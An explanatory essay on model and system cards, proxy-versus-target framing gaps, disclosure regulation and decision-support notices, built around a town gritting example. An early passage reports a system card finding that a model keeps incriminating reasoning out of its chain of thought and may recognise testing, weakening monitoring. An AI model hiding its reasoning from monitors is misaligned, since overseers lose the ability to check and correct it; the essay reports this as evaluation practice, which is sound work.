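AI laboratories publish system cards for their most capable models. These are much longer than model cards and consist largely of test results. A general-purpose model has no single task, so a laboratory can mainly disclose how it framed its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is fairly open about this. OpenAI built one set of safety tests around difficult conversations in which its existing models had not yet responded ideally, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. The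 score is the share of responses and actions that comply with OpenAI's own safety policies, which is a proxy for avoiding harm.

OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards that surround the released model. It also left them out when testing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, but it kept protections on when testing how the model treats users under 18. Readers need these notes to interpret the scores. The jailbreak scores, for example, favour the new model over older ones because OpenAI used attacks designed to defeat the older ones. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking system it had not used to train the new model, to check that the model's resistance extended beyond its training.

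One disclosure comes close to stating a proxy and its target. OpenAI wants to measure how often a model thinks about how it will be graded or monitored, but it can count only the thoughts that the model writes in its chain of thought, the working it produces before answering. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the section to make this limit more prominent. The limit matters because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information there. A low count could mean that the model rarely thinks about grading or that it rarely writes those thoughts down.

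OpenAI also cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. It advises reading the results alongside its findings on whether the model recognises that it is being tested.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, includes similar disclosures. Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the safeguards it adds in production. It used a variant with reduced safety training to measure how well the model could plan and run a covert influence campaign. These choices help show what the underlying model can do, but the results don't describe the product customers get.

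A laboratory can't document the gaps in a customer's task. If the town built its gritting agent on one of these models, the laboratory wouldn't know that the town was using police reports as a stand-in for injuries, so the town would have to document that gap in a card of its own.

### Drafting cards with a language model

Writing cards takes time, and language models can do some of the work. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) gave a language model the research papers, configuration files and other documents for 48 models and had it draft cards using Mitchell and colleagues' template plus two extra sections. Of these drafts, 54% were entirely correct, and the rest had a median of one inaccurate section or subsection. The drafts resembled the developers' own cards least in sections that require judgment, such as Caveats and Recommendations, and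 many framing gaps would have to go in those sections.

Draft quality depended most on the research paper, which many models don't have. Toma and colleagues also chose popular models that already had cards of at least 1,000 words, so the results may not carry over to the poorly documented models that most need help.

The usual ways of scoring drafts can miss a framing gap too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, built a benchmark from 2,541 models and datasets. The language model drafts a card from the research paper alone, and Zhang and colleagues compare it with a reference card based on the paper, the code repository and the Hugging Face page. One of their measures is

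Completeness = |K(draft) ∩ K(reference)| / |K(reference)|

where K is the set of fields that a card fills in. The measure is therefore the share of the reference card's completed fields that the draft also completes. If the developers of the gritting system never wrote down that police reports stand in for injuries, the reference card won't mention it, and a draft that leaves it out can still score a perfect 1.

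Agreement between models offers little reassurance. Zhang and colleagues used three language models to prepare material for the reference cards, and all three wrote very similar text about ethical considerations, mainly because the sources contained little on the subject. The team also found a trade-off between completing more fields and staying faithful to the source across the drafting models it tested.

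Reorganising existing cards is a safer use of language models. Toma and colleagues had one move the contents of the 48 cards into the standard sections and write "Not available" wherever the original had nothing. The median card lost 4.5% of its items of information. The reorganised cards show readers which sections are empty, but can't show what the developer left out.

### A worked entry

The fields missing from the standard template would fit on a single page. Here is an entry for the gritting system, with invented figures.

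| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Predicts | Collisions on each street overnight that drivers will report to the police |
| Stands for | Injuries on ice, to anyone |
| Where the two part | People who fall while walking rarely tell the police. Last winter the hospital treated 120 people for injuries on ice, and 85 of them had been on foot. The list ranks footpaths too low, especially the one outside the care home. It also ranks Church Hill too low, because regular salting has prevented collisions there. |
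| Accuracy | The 50 streets at the top of each night's list accounted for 34 of last winter's 40 reported collisions, but only 41 of the 120 injuries. |
| Data used | Road temperatures, traffic counts and the forecast, as of 4 pm |
| What you may know that the system doesn't | Water on the road, a blocked drain, or an event that will bring people out on foot. If you have seen water on a street and frost is likely, add the street whatever its rank. |
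| Cases not covered | Freezing rain, which did not occur in the ten winters of records. Do not rely on the list on those nights. |
| Options not considered | Closing a street, or sending people to salt a footpath by hand |
| Assumes | Both lorries will start, the depot has enough salt for 50 streets, and the drivers will follow the list. |
| Next review | May, when the hospital's winter figures arrive, or sooner if the town changes the lorries' routes |

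The hospital figures make the entry useful. A sentence such as "the list may not reflect all injuries" would be accurate, but the manager couldn't use it to decide whether to move one street or twenty. The figures also let readers compare the system's accuracy on the proxy with its accuracy on something closer to the target, though hospital records are a proxy too.

An author writing in June can't know which water main will burst in January, so the entry describes the kinds of facts to look for and what to do about them. The manager has to supply the particular fact on the night. The entry leaves out whether the sky is clear to keep the card short, since knowing this wouldn't change her decision about Mill Lane under the original penalties.

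### Upkeep, length and readers

A common objection is that cards go out of date. In *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), Yang, Wen and colleagues, who studied the documentation of 240 popular open-source projects, describe model cards as static in practice and hard to maintain across versions. Mamirov and colleagues likewise report that developers rarely update a model's documentation after major changes to the model.

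The large laboratories revise their cards after publication. OpenAI changed the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in September 2026, and one change corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had a list of corrections two days after publication. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists addenda for later models, including one to the Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra. Readers of an addendum may have to consult more than one document to work out the current position.

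Length is a bigger problem for system cards. The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card runs to 319 pages, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a detailed review of it, by its own account skips parts and passes quickly over what had changed little since earlier cards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also focuses on what is new in the November card. Reading for changes is a sensible way to get through a long document, but it could miss a framing gap that has been in every version.

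There is little direct evidence about who reads cards. The closest is an experiment by Liang and colleagues on 42 popular models with little or no documentation. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model, taking about 40 minutes per card. The team compared downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards with those of 92 similar models, and found a moderate increase associated with the new cards. Downloads don't show that anyone read the limitations, though, because a long card may simply make a model look well maintained.

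Mitchell and colleagues hoped that cards would also help people affected by a model seek a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) raises the concern that the format suits practitioners and regulators better. The pedestrian who slips outside the care home is unlikely to look up the gritting system's card, and the manager probably won't open it at six on a cold evening. The person who buys or sets up the system is more likely to read it, and could copy the two or three lines that affect the night's decision onto the list.

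## Whether disclosure has to be required by law

Few developers voluntarily describe their models' limitations at length. A legislature could require them to, but economists have a well-known argument that such a law is unnecessary, because buyers will treat a developer's silence as an admission of serious limitations.

### The argument that no rule is needed

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that when sellers can prove how good their products are, all but those with the worst products may end up doing so. Economists call this unraveling.

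Suppose the town is shopping for a gritting system. Each vendor knows what share of injuries on ice happens on the streets its system would pick. That share is equally likely to be 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and the town will pay £1,000 for each percentage point. A vendor can publish its figure or withhold it, but can't publish a false one.

| Vendors keeping quiet | What the town offers a quiet vendor | Who does better by publishing |
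|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | £50,000 | the 80% vendor, who gets £80,000 |
| 20%, 40%, 60% | £40,000 | the 60% vendor, who gets £60,000 |
| 20%, 40% | £30,000 | the 40% vendor, who gets £40,000 |
| 20% | £20,000 | nobody |

In each row, the town offers the average value of the vendors who are still quiet, and the best of them leaves the group by publishing its figure. By the end, the town can infer that a vendor who is still quiet has a figure of 20%, so it has learned every vendor's figure without a law requiring anyone to publish.

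The result depends on several conditions. Vendors must know their own figures, and the town must know that they do. Publishing must be nearly free. The town must know which figures are better and follow the reasoning to the end. Vendors must also be unable to lie, which in practice usually requires a law against fraud, so even this argument relies on some regulation.

If one condition fails and proving a figure requires a £15,000 audit, the 60% vendor still publishes, because it gets £45,000 after paying for the audit and only £30,000 if it stays silent. The 40% vendor would get £25,000 if it published, so it stays silent, and the town can't tell it from the 20% vendor.

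Voluntary disclosure can also fail when buyers can't tell whether a seller has anything to disclose, as Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Suppose half the vendors have never compared their lists with hospital records and so have no figure to publish. A silent vendor may then be hiding its figure or may not have one. The town's offer to silent vendors settles at about £43,300, and a vendor that knows its figure is 40% can take that offer without revealing it. This is a realistic worry for framing gaps, since developers often haven't checked what their proxy leaves out.

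People may also fail to draw the inference. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game that met the theory's other conditions. One player, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Both players knew that receivers earned more for accurate guesses and that senders earned more when the guess was higher. Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. When the sender said nothing, many receivers guessed too high. Senders' expectations about those guesses were accurate on average, so those who kept quiet were mostly responding sensibly to credulous receivers.

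Receivers became more sceptical when they learned the true number after every round. Overseers seldom get feedback like that. The roads manager will not find out right away what the vendor left off the card, and if she has only police reports, she may never find out. Other experiments fit the theory better. Li and Schipper (2020), in *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games*, found that most participants reasoned through a fairly large number of the steps, although practice with two quality levels did not carry over well to games with four.

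### Silence about something the buyer has never considered

Framing gaps pose a deeper problem than credulity because overseers may not know what to ask about. The town in the example knows to ask about injuries. Suppose instead that everyone at the town hall has been thinking only about drivers. A vendor truthfully reports that its system would cover 85% of collisions, but doesn't mention that it would cover only 10% of falls by pedestrians. The town has an answer to every question it had, so it has no reason to suspect that the vendor left anything out.

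Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021) analysed this kind of case in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games with Unawareness*. In standard game theory, all players have the same complete description of the game. In their version, a player's description may lack some features, and the player reasons only within that description. They assume players are cautious, meaning a player doesn't completely rule out any move by an opponent that could still make sense. Cautious players reproduce the unraveling result when everyone is aware of everything. When the buyer is unaware of some feature, unraveling can fail, however clever the buyer is, because the buyer can't hold any belief, even an uncertain one, about a feature it has never thought of.

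Competition might solve the problem. A vendor whose system does well on footpaths has good reason to mention pedestrians, and once it does, the town will ask the other vendors about them. This is probably the best argument for relying on the market, and it works when at least one seller knows about the gap and has a product without it. The health software that predicted cost instead of medical need is a discouraging example. The actuaries' review judged such tools on how well they predicted cost, so a vendor with a better measure of need would have looked worse in it. The issue came up only when outside researchers with access to a hospital's records raised it.

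### The American rule and its repeal

American hospitals have had something like a legal list of questions about predictive tools since January 2025. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies hospitals' patient-record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but nearly all acute-care hospitals outside the federal system use certified software. Any certified product that supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the requirement's repeal, lists the attributes, which include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, its known risks, its training data, its performance and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the risks of their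 tools.

One attribute was a description of the tool's output, so the developer of a cost-predicting tool would have had to state that it predicts cost. No attribute required the developer to state what cost was a proxy for or how closely the two matched, although a candid developer could have explained that under known limitations. A hospital committee would have had to work that out itself, but it could at least have read that the tool predicted cost.

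ONC released its HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026. The rule removes both the source attributes and the risk-management requirement, effective 28 December. The agency had proposed cutting 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but cut 14. It kept the privacy and security criteria it had proposed to drop, but went ahead with removing the source attributes. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule should save $1.55 billion, a figure that covers all of its changes, most of them unrelated to AI.

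The agency explained its reasons in the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025). Developers had told it that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes while caring for patients. After almost a year, ONC had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at one, or that the requirement had led anyone to withdraw a bad algorithm or test one on local data. When it created the requirement, the agency had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from hospitals choosing better sepsis models, but it now believed those benefits were not appearing. It also accepted the developers' complaint that the requirement bound them but not the many other companies that sell similar tools and that ONC has no power to regulate. It argued that the burden was slowing innovation, and cited a January 2025 executive order on removing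 barriers to AI.

There is little evidence about use. The statement about clinicians' lack of time comes from a letter that the trade association for record-software developers sent in April 2025, less than four months after the requirement began. ONC gave no counts of how often users opened the attributes, though earlier in the same document it gave counts for a different criterion it proposed dropping, including the 66 million medications that one large developer's customers had reconciled using the feature. The lack of public evidence means little if nobody was collecting or publishing any.

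The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), whose members specialise in health data, made this complaint in its comment on the proposal. AMIA (2026) asked what literature review or monitoring supported the agency's finding, and argued that less than a year of experience could not show whether the requirement worked. It also argued that the attributes are mainly for the committees that decide whether a health system should adopt a tool, and that these committees then advise the clinicians. If so, counting how many nurses open a screen during a shift is the wrong test. AMIA also pointed out that developers had already paid to comply, so repeal would save only the cost of upkeep.

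The opponents had little direct evidence of use either. AMIA cited an American Medical Association survey in which 78% of physicians said information on how a tool's performance is monitored would be useful, and 72% said the same of validation data. These figures measure what physicians say they want. AMIA's own physician members said they wouldn't trust a tool without the chance to check how its developer trained it, but AMIA conceded they might not always take that chance. WEDI, an industry group for health data exchange, reported second-hand that physicians found the decision-support requirement valuable.

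The California Department of Justice (2026) offered something closer to evidence that the requirement is needed. In an inquiry into hospitals' use of such software, which began in August 2022, the Department found that many hospitals relied on the vendor's own assurance that a tool was fair and knew little about how the vendor had built it. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether that reduced bias. In its letter, the Department cites the cost-for-need case as an example of what can go wrong, and argues that if clinicians struggle with the attributes, the agency should improve them. The inquiry began more than two years before the requirement took effect, so it is better evidence that hospitals lacked information than that the attributes supplied it.

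Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and that some made the same point about committees being the real readers. ONC acknowledged that transparency has value but went ahead with the removal. Its final reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the attributes during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. But many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so of these two, only the discrimination rule applies to them. That rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs such as race or sex, and California argued that this would be much harder without the attributes.

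The EHR Association (2026), whose letter the agency had relied on, welcomed the final rule in general terms and did not mention source attributes.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act goes further on paper. Its main documentation duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, along with safety components of products that EU law already regulates. Under the Act, a "provider" develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" uses it.

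| Provision | What the provider has to do | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, technical documentation | Describe the system's general logic, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system is designed to optimise for, why the performance metrics are appropriate, and foreseeable unintended outcomes | Regulators, and an outside assessor where the Act requires one |
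| Article 13, instructions for use | State the intended purpose, the accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and, where appropriate, what input data the system needs | The deployer |
| Article 14, human oversight | Design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, stay alert to over-reliance, and override it | The people who oversee the system |

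Annex IV comes very close to requiring disclosure of the framing. A provider that has to write down what its system optimises for, and the assumptions behind that choice, will have trouble avoiding any mention of the proxy target. Article 10, on data, also requires providers to formulate their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which closely describes the relation between Y and Y\*.

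The answers go into the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities. The deployer gets the instructions for use, and Article 13 doesn't expressly require those to name the proxy or explain how it differs from the target. Arguably, it does so indirectly, because the instructions must let the deployer interpret the output properly, and nobody can do that with a health score without knowing that it predicts cost. But a provider could also decide that an accuracy figure and some general cautions are enough. If the gritting system came under these rules, the line about police reports would certainly belong in the regulator's file, but people could dispute whether the manager's instructions had to include it.

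The three provisions also do not cover every kind of gap. Deployers should learn about some missing cases from the section on foreseeable risks, and about some missing inputs from the data specifications. But none of the provisions clearly requires disclosure of options that the system never considers, such as closing the street.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. There is therefore no record yet of how providers fill in Annex IV or whether anyone acts on what they write.

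The Act already places a similar requirement on providers of general-purpose models. Since August 2025 they have had to document their key design choices, their assumptions and what the model is designed to optimise for, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. This documentation, too, is for the authorities. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to a separate, shorter description.

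### The policy question

Opponents of a mandate can agree that buyers need this information and still doubt that a law will get it to them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, argue that mandated disclosure fails across many fields because people don't read what they receive or can't use it, and that lawmakers keep choosing it because it looks cheap. Developers who write to satisfy a regulator tend to write cautiously, so a legal duty could easily produce more of the general warnings that already fill many model cards. Readers can also miss the one item that matters in a list of 31. And a mandate that covers only some sellers may push buyers towards those who don't have to disclose anything.

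Hospitals can obtain some disclosure without a law. They can write the attributes into their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises, and can go further than a federal list by demanding a test on their own patients. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, had introduced its own model card to 36 health systems by the end of 2025, according to the California Department of Justice. A voluntary template is easier to revise than a regulation when the technology changes.

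One argument for a mandate is that some buyers can't get disclosure on their own. A large hospital group has lawyers and an AI committee, while a small rural hospital may take whatever the vendor offers. AMIA worried that once features stop being a condition of certification, developers may sell them as paid extras that smaller providers can't afford. A common list of required disclosures also lets buyers compare products and makes it easier to hold developers to what they wrote.

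Some evidence from other markets suggests that mandatory disclosure helps even where sellers were already free to disclose. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied salad dressings in New York supermarkets before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Low-fat dressings already had labels, as the unraveling argument predicts, but most of the fattiest ones did not. Sales of those dressings fell when the law required labels on them too, so shoppers had evidently not taken a missing label as a sign of high fat. Those shoppers already knew about fat, whereas a buyer who has never thought about proxy targets doesn't know to ask about them. For that buyer, the most useful part of a mandate may be learning what to ask. Once the town has seen a box marked "Stands for", it can ask the same question of vendors the law doesn't cover.

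This reasoning supports a much narrower law than the one ONC repealed. Developers would have to tell whoever buys or sets up the system what it predicts, what that stands in for, and how they compared the two. ONC's limited evidence concerns clinicians at the bedside, so it doesn't count against such a rule.

The developer should also have to say when nobody has made the comparison. In the earlier example, the 40% vendor could hide its figure because its silence looked like ignorance. If ignorant vendors had to declare themselves, it would have to publish its figure, lie, or stand out as the only vendor that said nothing. But the town would assign the average value, £50,000, to a vendor that truthfully said it hadn't made the comparison, which is more than the 40% vendor would get if it published its figure. A vendor that suspects a bad result would therefore do better not to look, so where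 hospital records or similar data exist, the law would have to require the comparison as well as the disclosure.

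## Telling a decision-maker what a model cannot see

The buyer who learns what a system leaves out may not be the person who acts on its output. The town could print a reminder of what the system leaves out at the top of every gritting list, so that the roads manager reads it just before she decides. Few researchers have tested whether such reminders help, because most experiments on decision support give people and the model the same facts.

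### The house-price experiment

In the most direct test, Holstein and colleagues asked 664 people to predict the sale prices of 24 houses. People saw eight facts about each house, such as the year of construction, along with a model's prediction. The first 12 houses were for training, and people learned the actual price after each prediction. The other 12 were the test, and people got no feedback on them. Everyone earned $6, and the most accurate 10% earned another $6.

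The researchers had withheld three of the eight facts from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the house's materials and finish. The model was 69.8% accurate without them and would have been 80.6% accurate with all eight. The missing facts would have raised the model's prediction for half the houses and lowered it for the other half, so nobody could do well just by adding something to every price.

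One group of participants got no notice about the missing facts. Another got a single notice at the start of training, listing the three facts the model lacked. The last group got the same notice at the start and again beside every house, with the three facts highlighted in yellow and a suggestion that people "may want to take this into consideration".

| Group | How much closer people came to the true price than the model did, on average |
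|---|---|
| No notice | $17,466 |
| One notice at the start | $15,560 |
| A notice at every house | $20,226 |

All three groups beat the model, but neither kind of notice significantly improved accuracy. People who saw a notice at every house did about $2,800 better than people who saw none. That difference could be due to chance, though the result doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

The constant notices did change how people reached their answers. Holstein and colleagues tried to reproduce people's predictions using only the model's prediction and the three missing facts. Their error fell by almost half in the group with constant notices, and the whole change came from people who had spent a lot of time browsing houses for sale. In the other groups, many of these people seemed to ignore the model. One wrote that its predictions "did not help my own predictions at all", partly because they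 were missing information. With a notice beside each house, experienced people more often started from the model's price and adjusted it for the bathrooms and the finish.

The single notice made less experienced people worse at the task. The effect was small and only just statistically significant, and it came from one of several comparisons, so it may be due to chance. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the notice lowered these people's trust in the model without helping them use it. Repeating the notice at every house may have confined their doubts to the three facts it listed.

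Better use of the sources didn't lead to better predictions, most likely because people didn't need the help. In comments at the end, 80% of participants mentioned using at least one of the missing facts, and people who had seen no notice had learned to use them too. Anyone can scan eight facts in a few seconds, and 12 rounds of feedback showed people which ones mattered. Workers on a child-abuse hotline have hundreds of items of data and may wait months to learn how a case turned out, if they ever do. Holstein and colleagues expect notices to help more in such settings, but their experiment didn't test this.

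Adjusting for something the model can't see can also lead to double counting. The type of heating predicts a house's price fairly well by itself, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, because the other facts already contained most of the same information. Someone who raises the model's price because of the heating therefore counts that information twice. Less experienced people who got a notice tried to use the heating during training, but stopped once the feedback showed that it didn't help. The roads manager might make the same mistake with Bridge Street. She knows that it's in shade all winter and the system has no data on shade, but the road temperatures already reflect it.

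### Giving the algorithm a constant weight

In the house-price experiment, people had extra information about every house. Overseers more often know something extra only now and then, so they have to decide each time how far to depart from the system's output. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people tend to skip that decision. They blend the two forecasts in the same proportions every time:

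final forecast = w × own forecast + (1 − w) × algorithm's forecast

where w is the weight a person puts on their own forecast. The mistake is to keep w constant, whether or not the person knows something that the algorithm lacks.

Suppose the gritting system also forecasts how many tonnes of salt the lorries will need. On an ordinary night it forecasts 20 tonnes, which is correct. The manager, who tends to guess low, forecasts 16. On the night of the burst main, water has spread to streets that will need another 6 tonnes. The system still forecasts 20. The manager has seen the water, so she adds 6 to her usual guess and gets 22.

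| Method | Ordinary night (needs 20 tonnes) | Burst main (needs 26 tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 20 | 20 |
| Manager alone | 16 | 22 |
| Half and half (w = 0.5) | 18 | 21 |
| System's forecast plus 6 tonnes for the leak | 20 | 26 |

The manager who splits the difference departs from the system's forecast on the ordinary night, when she has no reason to, and stays too close to it on the night of the leak. Choosing another constant weight won't fix this. She will be 4w tonnes short on the ordinary night and 6 − 2w tonnes short on the night of the leak, so changing w to reduce one shortage increases the other. She can get both nights right only by starting from the system's forecast and adding what the leak requires.

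Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in three online experiments. In the first, people predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to use a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In the second, the researchers told people which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and error fell by 25%. In the third, they steered people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and error fell by 34%.

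These results are much more encouraging than those of the house-price experiment. This may be because a list of the algorithm's features helps most when people have to work out, case by case, whether they know anything the algorithm doesn't take into account. If the manager can see that the system uses road temperatures, traffic counts and the forecast, she can tell that it probably accounts for the shade on Bridge Street already, and that it doesn't account for the burst main.

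A theoretical argument also supports asking people for an adjustment. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* studies algorithms that take a person's judgment as an input. It compares asking people for their own forecast with asking how much the algorithm should change its forecast to allow for information it doesn't use. In the paper's mathematical model, the second question leads to more accurate predictions because people's judgments contain random error. The salt example has a similar logic, since of the manager's estimates, only the one for the leak was sound.

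### What call screeners caught and what they didn't know

Since August 2016, hotline workers in Allegheny County have used software that scores the risk in each call from 1 to 20. After the launch, faulty database queries returned zeros for some inputs, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017.

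Workers caught many of the scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those with underestimated scores for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. The outcomes supported their decisions, as the agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in the underestimated group and 15% of those in the other group.

Workers were less consistent about scores that were too high, and showed a comparable pattern only at the top of the scale, where the software marked calls as mandatory investigations and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss one. Workers overrode that label more often when it was a mistake, but they still investigated 57% of the mislabeled calls, compared with 66% of all calls with the label.

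The workers did this without any notice, since nobody had yet discovered the fault. They could hear the caller and open the county's records, which still showed the correct information. Many had also learned the job before the software arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions mattered, though they couldn't test them separately in historical data. They are also unsure whether showing workers the score's inputs would have helped. Workers might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records. The case is therefore better evidence for leaving people an independent source of information than for any particular wording on the screen.

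Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, watched and interviewed nine of the county's call screeners and four supervisors. These workers had a lot of information that the software lacked. One score appeared to be high mainly because the data included a father who the screener knew was in jail and had no contact with the child. Another was low, but a relative whose presence worried the caller was visiting the family. Screeners also recognised when separated parents were repeatedly reporting each other, which could raise the score without any new danger to the child. Since 2018 the software had included the current allegation, but only as a broad category such as "Neglect".

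Most of the workers knew very little about what data the software used. One asked the interviewer which features went into the score. The county had published documents about the software online, but it deliberately told its own workers little because the designers feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Workers tried to learn how it worked by betting on what a score would be, and sometimes by running the software with a family member left out to see how much the score changed. The secrecy had given them a reason to experiment with the inputs, which is close to the manipulation the county wanted to prevent.

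A list of what a model lacks should carry less of this risk than a list of what it uses, because a screener who learns that the software has no access to the caller's account can't use that fact to change the score. Some screeners would probably also have learned something from the list. According to Holstein and colleagues, earlier research in the county found that some workers realised the software couldn't draw on the call and others didn't.

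The workers better understood the limits of the software's target. The software predicts whether the county will later remove a child from home, while the workers were asking whether the allegations meant that a child was in danger now. They knew the difference and allowed for it when they used the score, so a notice about the inputs would probably have helped them more than one about the target.

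*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) suggests what can happen when workers do understand the inputs. It reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in another American county, covering 4,681 cases. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate and could consult the tool for a randomly selected group of them. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. The teams didn't simply follow the scores, and notes from their discussions suggest that they paid more attention to things the tool didn't cover, such as changes in a family's circumstances since its earlier contact with the agency.

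Grimon and Mills partly credit the workers' clear understanding of the tool's inputs. The tool drew on past child-welfare records that the workers could look up themselves, so they knew roughly what the score summarised and could spend their time on other information. But the trial compared having the tool with not having it, so workers may instead have benefited because the tool saved them time or because they discussed each case as a group. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, found that supervisors who saw a risk score directed more services and foster placements to the children with the highest scores, and that later reports of maltreatment fell. Neither trial varied what workers knew about the inputs, so it is unclear how much that knowledge helped.

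### Persuasive reasoning and overconfidence

Other things on the screen can weaken the effect of a notice. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people act as hiring managers with help from a language model. In the first 20 rounds, people and the model both saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, people also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either education or experience. The researchers told everyone plainly that the model didn't have this rating. In every round, people made an initial decision, saw the model's recommendation, and then made a final decision.

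Some people saw only the recommendation. Others also saw a brief or long version of the reasoning that led to it.

| What people saw | Agreement with the model, without the extra rating | Agreement, with the extra rating | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief reasoning | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long reasoning | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

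Everyone rightly relied on the model less once they had information it lacked. But people who saw its reasoning kept more of their trust in it and gained less from the extra rating. Neither shortening the reasoning nor having people commit to an answer first solved the problem. A fluent argument based on education and experience can apparently make a candidate's personality seem less important, even to someone who knows the model had no information about it.

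The losses were only two or three percentage points, and some of that may reflect a better start, since the reasoning made decisions slightly more accurate in the early rounds. Everyone got the same notice, so the experiment can't show how much the notice helped. It also used members of the public and an artificial formula for who should be hired. Chen and colleagues point out that experts could be more confident in their own knowledge, or more easily swayed by reasoning in their field's jargon.

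A notice about what a model cannot see can also lead people to rely on the model too little, especially if they don't have the missing information themselves. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) studied 150 loan specialists who had nothing to add to an AI system's risk score, because the score already captured everything useful in the applications. Their decisions were 4 percentage points more accurate when they saw only whether the score was above 50% than when they saw the exact figure. Specialists who thought they had less to add responded more to the system's signals. Telling such people that the model "doesn't have the whole picture" could encourage them to override it with hunches. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that when people gave an AI system's predictions too little weight in fact-checking, the main cause was overconfidence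 in their own judgment, and distrust of the system mattered less.

### When to use a notice and how to word it

A notice should help most when the overseer has a relevant fact only some of the time, can't easily work out whether the system has it too, and gets little feedback. The burst main meets all three conditions. The fact also has to add information to the inputs the system already uses and be important enough to change the decision. Developers often can't check from data whether the fact adds information, because nobody has recorded it. They may have to ask people who know the work whether another input already reflects it.

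A gap that is the same every night doesn't need a nightly notice. The system will always rank the care-home footpath too low, so the town can add the footpath to the list permanently instead of relying on the manager to remember it each evening.

For gaps that do vary, the evidence favours specific wording. The single notice in the house-price experiment at least named the missing facts, and a vaguer warning could easily do more harm. The town might print this:

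> This list uses road temperatures, traffic counts and the forecast as of 4 pm. It does not use reports of water on the road. On past evenings when water was running across Mill Lane, ice formed 9 times in 10, although the system had put the chance at 20%. If you have seen or heard of water on any street today, that street belongs on the list. Otherwise, the missing water reports are no reason to change it.

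The manager can see the system's inputs, so she can check whether the list already accounts for something she knows. The figures give her an idea of how far to depart from the list, which naming the missing inputs alone wouldn't. She can answer the question with an adjustment to the list, as in the third experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, so she doesn't have to draw up her own list and average the two. The last sentence is for the many evenings when she knows nothing that the system lacks.

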